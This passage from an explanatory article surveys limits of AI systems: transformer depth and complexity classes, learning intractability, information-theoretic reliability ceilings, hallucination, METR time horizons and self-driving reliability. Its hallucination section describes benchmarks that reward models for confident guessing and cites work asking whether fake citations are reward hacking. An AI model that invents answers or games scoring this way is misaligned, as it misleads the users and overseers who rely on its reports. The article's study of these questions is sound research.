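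The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes a token for every step, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, moves right, writes an X in cell 1, moves right again, writes a Y in cell 2 and moves left. To find what the machine now reads, the transformer adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), looks for the most recent step at cell 1, and copies the X. Attention can do each of these operations in a fixed number of layers.

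So the theorem about TC0 does not apply to current models, which routinely write thousands of intermediate tokens. But writing out every step is slow. At 100 tokens a second, a million shuffles take almost three hours, while an ordinary program would need a fraction of a second. By the end, the model also has to compare each new token with about two million earlier ones. A method that takes n³ steps on an input of 1,000 tokens requires a billion written steps, which would take nearly four months and fill thousands of context windows of 256,000 tokens, the size Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. Extra layers are much more efficient for problems such as the cup game, since a few dozen can replace hundreds of thousands of written steps. A scaffold is more efficient still when it lets the model write a ten-line program and run it on a computer.

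### What a network can represent and what training finds

All these theorems are about whether there are weights that solve a given problem. Training may not find such weights even when they exist, so failures in puzzle experiments are weak evidence about the limits of the architecture.

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It lies within TC0, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed that a transformer can do it perfectly, by choosing its weights by hand. Trained transformers, however, have great difficulty with it on long strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why. Changing any single symbol reverses the right answer, and a network with weights that make it this sensitive to every symbol stops working if those weights change slightly. Training adjusts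 the weights in small steps that each reduce the error, so it tends to settle on other weights. The task is easier when the transformer writes out a running answer, because each step then depends on only two symbols.

For other problems, training results match the theory. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard regular languages, the depth the networks needed closely matched the depth in the proofs. This makes the theory more useful to a developer choosing the number of layers, but the result comes from small, well-defined tasks with plenty of examples. No comparable theorem covers writing a legal brief or running a shop, because nobody has defined those tasks precisely enough to prove anything about them.

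### Limits that apply to every computer

Some authors claim to have proved much broader limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* includes an argument that language models must make some errors, however large they get. The argument uses diagonalization, the method behind Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. Suppose we number all the models in some family and all the questions one could ask them, then define the "correct" answer to each question as anything other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one question.

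The argument is valid, but its assumptions aren't specific to neural networks. It applies to any list of programs that always give an answer, including chess programs, databases and whatever might replace the transformer. It is also compatible with excellent performance, because it requires only one wrong answer from each model, and the "correct" answers are constructed only to contradict the list. The argument doesn't identify any question that people want answered and that models will go on getting wrong.

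Undecidable problems, such as Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop, are a more serious limit because people care about some of them. But this limit also applies to every computer, whatever software it runs.

Undecidability is a reason to prefer people to machines only if human thought is not computation. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that it is not. He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and said that a mathematician can see that the statement is true. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by assuming that the rules are consistent, and a computer given the same assumption can derive the same conclusion. Few philosophers or computer scientists accept Penrose's argument. It would also apply to all computers,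 so it gives no reason to replace deep learning with another kind of program.

### Whether learning to behave like a person is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that nobody can produce human-like AI by learning from data in a practical amount of time, and that the systems companies build in the near future will at best be decoys. They imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time to use.

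Their proof depends on NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one might take very long. Sudoku puzzles of any size are an example. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The argument goes as follows:

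1. Human behaviour consists of pairs of a situation and an acceptable response, drawn from some probability distribution.
2. To learn it is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds acceptably more often than chance. This sets the bar low, in the engineer's favour.
3. A practical learning method has to find such a program fast whenever one exists.
4. It is NP-hard to distinguish data that a short program can reproduce perfectly from data on which no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara had proved a result of this kind in 2022.
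5. The engineer's method could make that distinction. She would run it on the data and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, the data would be of the first kind, and otherwise of the second.

A practical learning method would therefore solve NP-hard problems quickly. Almost all specialists think this is impossible, even for programs that use random numbers. If they are right, no such method exists.

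Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objecting to what the proof assumes about the data. The first premise refers to human behaviour, but the later steps need a method that works for every distribution, including artificial ones built to encode NP-hard puzzles. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour resembles those artificial distributions. They proved that no method can learn everything a short program can do, which leaves open whether some method can learn human behaviour.

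Replacing human behaviour with photographs of cats and dogs shows the gap in the argument. The situation becomes a photograph, and the response becomes the word "cat" or "dog". Every step still holds, so the argument would also prove that learning to tell cats from dogs is intractable. But networks have done this well for more than a decade, because real photographs have regularities that an arbitrary distribution lacks, and networks happen to be good at learning such regularities.

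Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and it would have to account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system finds easily. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is among the easy cases either, so the question that van Rooij and colleagues claimed to settle remains open.

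Another reason NP-hardness is a poor guide to individual cases is that it describes the worst ones. Finding a reasonably short proof of a mathematical statement is NP-hard in general. Yet the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in complexity theory since the 1970s. The statements mathematicians care about are evidently not the worst cases.

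Even if the proof were repaired, the theorem would be no reason to prefer a rival to deep learning, because it covers every method of learning from data. A neurosymbolic system (one that combines a network with explicit rules) would face the same barrier unless its designers wrote most of its abilities by hand.

### The conjectures and the fall of one of them

The theorem that places fixed-depth transformers in TC0 and the results about diagonalization and undecidable problems need no unproved assumptions. The claim that the cup game lies outside TC0 depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different, and the claim about connectivity depends on a similar conjecture. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, because it must also exclude fast methods that use random numbers.

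In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, raising the question of how far to trust such assumptions. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and hundreds of papers relied on it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

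Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as 2 to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), ignoring a much smaller factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0, and the hypothesis is false.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, more than any computer could ever store. The disproof therefore does not make software faster. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic released a paper on its own disproof hours after OpenAI's announcement and explicitly made no claim in it about solving such problems in practice.

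None of the limits described above depended on the hypothesis. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, published two months before the disproof, doesn't use it. The intractability argument assumes only that NP-hard problems can't be solved in time bounded by a fixed power of n, and the new method is far slower than that. The method also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Computational Complexity points out that it brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

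A related group of results did lose an assumption that its proofs relied on. Josh Alman and Zhao Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), assumed a stronger version of the hypothesis to show that no method can compute attention accurately in much less than n² steps when the numbers inside a transformer can be large. That version is now known to be false too. Their conclusion may still be correct, but it concerns how quickly a transformer runs, not which problems it can solve.

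The disproof should also lower confidence in the remaining conjectures a little. Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the disproof, then raised it to 96% when the AI-written proofs of Valiant's conjecture appeared, because that conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

Whether TC0 and NC1 differ may not stay open for long either. As of August 2026 nobody had proved even that TC0 differs from P, which contains NC1, but AI systems may have begun to make progress on the size of logic circuits, where mathematicians had been stuck for decades. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers noticed a relevant argument in an OpenAI paper about multiplying matrices. If the argument is correct, which independent specialists have yet to confirm, any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs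 a number of gates that grows slightly faster than the length of the list. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that, for some problem in NC1, no fixed power of the input's length is enough gates when the circuit's depth is fixed. If the classes are equal, some fixed-depth circuits can follow the five cups, and so can a wide enough transformer. If they differ, the limit on a single pass is permanent, though a model can still get round it by writing down where the ball is.

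## Tasks for which the needed information is missing

In the cup game, the list of swaps contains everything a player needs to find the ball. If someone deletes a swap from the list, no amount of computation can recover it. Many everyday questions also lack information needed to answer them, and a theorem from July 2026 measures how much of the answer this leaves undetermined.

### The reliability ceiling

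Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, starts from two standard quantities in information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits, or well-chosen yes-or-no answers, that it takes to identify the right output Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of those bits that the input X supplies. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove:

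R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

Suppose a parcel is in one of eight lockers, all equally likely. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so finding the parcel takes three answers, and the entropy is 3 bits. The lockers stand in four rows of two, and the customer's message gives only the row. This rules out six lockers and supplies 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. Two lockers remain, and the best possible guess is right half the time.

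The ceiling can be higher or lower than the best possible success rate. If there are 64 lockers and the message narrows them down to four, it supplies 4 of the 6 bits needed, so the ceiling is again 2/3, but the best guess is now right only a quarter of the time. If 99 parcels in 100 go into locker 1 and the message contains no clue, the ceiling is 0, but a program that always answers "locker 1" is right 99% of the time.

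Majumdar proves that no model's output can remove more of the uncertainty than the ceiling allows. His proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message can lose information about something else but can't add any. So anything the output reveals about the locker must already have been in the input. The proof holds for any design and any number of parameters.

### Three kinds of task and what tools can repair

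Majumdar divides tasks by the reason, if any, that their ceiling is below 1. In arithmetic, formal proofs and programming to a complete specification, the input determines the right answer, so the ceiling is 1. He calls such tasks fully verifiable, though they can still be hard or, like Turing's halting problem, impossible.

Other tasks have a definite answer, but the input lacks some of the information that determines it. Majumdar's examples include factual questions, medical diagnosis and software requests with unstated requirements. A lookup, another test or a follow-up question can supply the missing information and make these tasks verifiable. He argues that no added context can do this for creative writing and open-ended advice, because what counts as correct depends on tastes that are not fixed.

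Whether a task belongs to this last group depends on how it is stated. "A good poem" has no single right answer, but a reader can report whether she likes a particular poem. Majumdar's evidence for the group is also indirect. On most writing benchmarks, the five best models have similar scores well below the maximum, whereas on mathematics benchmarks where the top models are this close, their scores are nearly perfect. A subjective ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness that all the models share. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

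Retrieval, in which the scaffold looks up documents and adds them to the input, can supply what is missing in the second kind of task. If the model can consult the locker register, it gains the missing bit and the ceiling rises from 2/3 to 1. Majumdar proves that such additions can never close more than the resolvable part of the gap. He includes calculators among the tools that raise the ceiling, but his theorem implies that they don't, because the result of a calculation follows from numbers already in the input. The ceiling for such a task is already 1, and a calculator helps the model get closer to it.

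### What the model already knows

The proof assumes that a model's output depends only on the prompt and on chance. But the output also depends on the model's weights, which store information from the training data. The question "When was Einstein born?" doesn't contain the date, but models answer it correctly because the date appears in many training texts.

The theorem sets no limit here on either reading. If facts about the world count as fixed, the question determines the answer and the ceiling is 1. If they count as unknown, as when Majumdar lists "missing world knowledge" as hidden context, the prompt lacks the date, but the weights then carry information about the hidden context, contrary to the proof's assumption.

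Counting the weights W as part of the input repairs the formula and gives a ceiling of I(X,W;Y)/H(Y). For factual questions, this ceiling can rise with scale, because a larger model trained on more text can store more facts. Majumdar himself observes that more capable models do better on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 scored the highest accuracy on its test of factual recall because xAI had scaled up the model's parameters and initial training.

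The ceiling does limit a model when the information it needs is not in the prompt, the weights, or anywhere else the model can look. The names of the people who stole from Anthropic's office shop were missing in this sense, and so is the result of next year's cup final.

Sometimes only the user has the needed information. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) treat the prompt as a narrow channel between the user's mind and the model. In their main example, a patient's pain has an exact severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Everyone between 0.6 and 0.7 reports a 7. The best estimate is 0.65, which is wrong by 0.025 on average, and neither data from more patients nor a larger model can reduce the error. They conclude that prompting alone can't turn a language model into a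 universal problem solver.

The mathematics is sound, but the pain scale conveys much less information than language can. One number from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 1,660. A doctor who heard only "7" would be no better off than the model, but the patient could add that the pain is closer to 6 than to 7 and gets worse at night. Mguni and colleagues propose images and external memory as ways to convey more information, and a model can also ask questions.

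### Whether developers can eliminate invented answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such answers to two stages of model development.

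Language models invent facts partly because of their initial training. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often a model will need such a birthday, using a rule that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays after initial training. It has learned that a date follows "was born on", so it produces a plausible date.

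The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Initial training pushes models towards calibration. The proof doesn't assume a transformer or next-token prediction, so another kind of system that learned to imitate text equally well would also invent birthdays.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table show how the models would score, per 100 questions, under two marking schemes.

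| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Points if each error costs one | −4 | −51 |

Under the usual marking, the model that guesses almost every time wins. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and at 70% it is −0.2.

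*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work that appeared in Nature, tested the idea. Four leading models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore leave the safeguard out. When the question stated a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score. With penalties of three or nine points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

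This is good evidence that ordinary scoring penalizes caution, but weaker evidence that scoring causes hallucinations, since the experiment didn't train any models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis doesn't empirically separate two possible causes: a model may lack the fact, or it may have learned that guessing is rewarded.

Other researchers consider hallucination inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* bases this on the diagonal argument, in which the "correct" answer is always something other than the model's answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". The two sides define hallucination differently. The diagonal argument counts "I don't know" as an error, so it rules out a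 model that answers everything correctly but not one that never makes anything up.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer design and calls for structural changes. But the theorem it cites, by Xu and colleagues, applies to every computable model, whatever its design.

Developers can therefore eliminate hallucinations in principle, but their models would leave more questions unanswered. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In one 2026 ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it is a very small model and was not among the leaders in accuracy. A model that knows very little can achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong.

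The test's main index, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best models scored slightly above 0. On a newer version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The most accurate model listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46. It got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered, so it still guessed on most of the questions it didn't know.

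Companies' own figures can look much better. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, then changed it to 2% the same afternoon. In the same edit, OpenAI lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. It described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Such percentages mean little unless the company also publishes the questions and how it counts errors.

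Web search supplies missing facts, but it doesn't remove all hallucinations. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 with conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of false references from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A model that finds the right source and still misreports it has the information it needs, so a better model could fix the problem.

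The same is true of mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get such questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4% in December 2026, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). If the questions contain all the necessary information, the reliability ceiling can't explain the other 7.6%.

### Predicting people's lives and public events

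A prediction may need information that doesn't exist yet. The best-known test of how well data can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organizers kept back part of the rest for the final scoring.

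The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used many methods, including complex machine learning. The organizers scored them by R², the share of the variation between families that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical formula that used four variables chosen by an expert.

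The challenge left open whether these outcomes can be predicted much more accurately. About 2,100 families with known outcomes are few examples for learning from 13,000 variables, so a method with more data might find patterns that the teams missed. But a 2024 follow-up study by Ian Lundberg and colleagues, based on interviews with 40 of the families, found reasons to expect much of the error to remain. The survey missed some influences on a child's life, and others arose only after the last data collection. A company that promises to predict every child's grades from such data is promising too much. The same limit would apply to a rule-based program or a social worker with the same data, and either could do better than the teams only by using the data more fully or by finding out more about the family.

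Public events leave more room for improvement, because a forecaster can keep reading the news. But testing AI on them is difficult because, as Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025, a test on past events can leak the answers through the model's training data or its search results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

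In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute extrapolated the trend to predict that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026.

Nobody knows the lowest Brier score a forecaster could reach. Even an ideal forecaster can only answer 50% for a fair coin, which scores 0.25, and elections and wars probably involve some chance of this kind too. Superforecasters did better than the models of 2025, so those models had not reached the best possible score, and a better system of any design could still improve on them. Once a system uses all the information available before an event, replacing it with a different kind of system won't improve the forecasts.

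## Long tasks and rare events

A system that has all the information it needs can still make a mistake partway through a long job. Since 2023 Yann LeCun has argued that such mistakes are fatal to language models. A model that writes one token at a time has some chance, e, of choosing a wrong one at each step, and he holds that a wrong token takes the text off the path to a correct answer. If the risk is the same at every step and the text never returns to the path, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

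(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, a model completes 10 steps correctly 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Reducing e to 0.1% only moves the problem to tasks ten times as long, because the model then completes 1,000 steps correctly 37% of the time.

### Equal, independent and permanent errors

The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on whether errors are equally likely at every step, independent of each other and impossible to undo.

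Real steps are not equally risky, because grammar or convention nearly determines most tokens in a text. Uneven risk doesn't by itself make success more likely. If five steps in a hundred each carry a 20% risk of error and the rest carry none, the average risk is still 1%, and the chance of success is 33%, slightly lower than if every step carried a 1% risk. But a report twice as long may contain no more hard decisions, and then the chance of success stays the same.

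Errors are not independent either. METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents (models with added software that lets them act on a computer) on software tasks, and normally runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a separate coin toss, all six results would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore came from tasks the model failed every time, rather than from random slips. This clustering makes long sequences more likely to succeed than the formula implies, but it also means that retrying often doesn't help.

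The premise that errors are permanent is the weakest. An agent that runs its program and gets an error message can fix the program. If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is still only 37%, so a fixed rate of correction fails on long enough tasks. A reliable check at regular intervals is enough for tasks of any length. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate divides 1,000 steps into ten stages of 100 and repeats each stage until it passes a perfect test. Each stage takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole task takes 2.7 times the work of a flawless run. Without the stage tests, the agent would need an average of about 23,000 attempts at the whole task.

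This kind of checking works best in mathematics, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. LeCun's formula implies that long proofs would be practically impossible if errors were permanent. Yet Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

Majumdar studied how a task's structure affects the build-up of errors. He proves that the accumulated error stays below a limit when each part of the output depends only on nearby parts, and gives program code as an example. He also proves that the error can't fall below a certain level without correction when distant parts depend on each other, and gives free-form writing as an example. Occasional correction by a perfect checker reduces the error. The code example is doubtful for large programs, where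 a change on the first page can break something thousands of lines later. Programs are easier to get right mainly because developers can test them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model works. METR began publishing time horizons in March 2025. It chose to measure length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

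METR pays professionals to do each task and combines the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate. It then runs an agent on all the tasks and fits a curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for an 80% success rate, as METR (2026) does in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives a horizon of h/4^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

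Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. METR had last added a model in May. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 | 70 minutes |
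| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 | 3.1 hours |

The choice of success rate can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the ranges overlap too much to be sure of either difference.

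These figures also allow a rough test of LeCun's formula. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, that would be 5.6 hours, but the fitted figure is 3.1 hours. The other models in the table also have shorter 80% horizons than a constant risk would give, with the smallest gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the largest for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk would predict, and less often on very long ones. This is probably because the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model, so models fail some ten-minute tasks and easily complete some day-long ones.

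This is bad news for anyone who needs high reliability. Extending the fitted curve to 99% success gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about three and a half minutes, while a constant risk of failure would give 15 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because a few broken tasks would distort it and measuring it would require far more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs it to complete about 300 varied tasks of similar length without failure, and METR has only 228 tasks of all lengths.

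METR is running out of hard tasks for testing AI models. METR (2026) reports that only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again described capabilities as improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

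The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and models released since late 2025 have 50% horizons well past this easier range. According to Todd, most forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress, predicting an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, when it arrived in April.

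### From test tasks to work inside a company

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they also rarely penalize a single mistake, as METR acknowledges, whereas one wrong payment or deleted file can ruin a real job. This matters for LeCun's argument because METR is testing agents mostly on tasks where they can recover from errors.

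OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates from internal figures that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

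In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He puts the gap between benchmark and reality at 33-fold and 41-fold, but those figures compare the companies' data with projected horizons for newer models. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon of 3.1 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's figure. Much of that gap could come from how METR times people. Its contractors are new to the material, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes them three hours could take an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes. Naam is right that a horizon measured by METR can't be read as hours of an employee's work, and METR gives the same warning.

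Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar, and that much of the recent gains probably came from code interpreters, automatic checks and scaffolds rather than larger models. If he is right, this supports his view that scaling alone is not enough, but it is also evidence against LeCun's premise, because agents use code interpreters and checks to catch their errors.

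### The march of nines

LeCun's formula concerns long tasks, but a system can also fail at a short task when it meets a situation it has hardly ever seen. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance software from 2017 to 2022, calls the struggle with such cases the "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every further nine takes about the same amount of work, and that his team had got through perhaps two or three in five years. He had taken a ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014, and the ride went perfectly.

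A perfect ride proves little about a self-driving car, as an invented example shows. Suppose the car's software mishandles any kind of situation it has encountered fewer than 100 times. A situation that arises once in 1,000 miles takes 100,000 miles of driving to learn. One that arises once in 10,000 miles takes a million miles, and one that arises once in a million miles takes 100 million. The share of ten-mile trips without trouble rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.999%, so a passenger hardly notices any improvement. If the company drives the same distance every year, each additional nine takes ten times as long as the one before. Karpathy's constant effort per nine is possible only if the fleet, or the use developers make of each mile, grows tenfold with each nine.

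The safer a car has to be, the more driving it also takes to prove that it is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same calculation gives the 300 faultless tasks needed for a 99% time horizon.

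A system often doesn't have to learn each rare situation separately, although the argument assumes it does. A sofa or a ladder in the road requires braking, so a car that has encountered one can cope with the other. Developers can also create rare events in simulation, and a car can usually slow down or stop when its predictions are uncertain.

Stopping or pulling over is not always safe, however. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi project in December 2024.

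### What Elon Musk promised and what Tesla offered

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has been giving dates for full self-driving for more than a decade.

| Date of prediction | What Musk predicted | What Tesla offered at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Steering within a lane and speed control, with a driver supervising |
| October 2016 | A trip from Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | No such trip |
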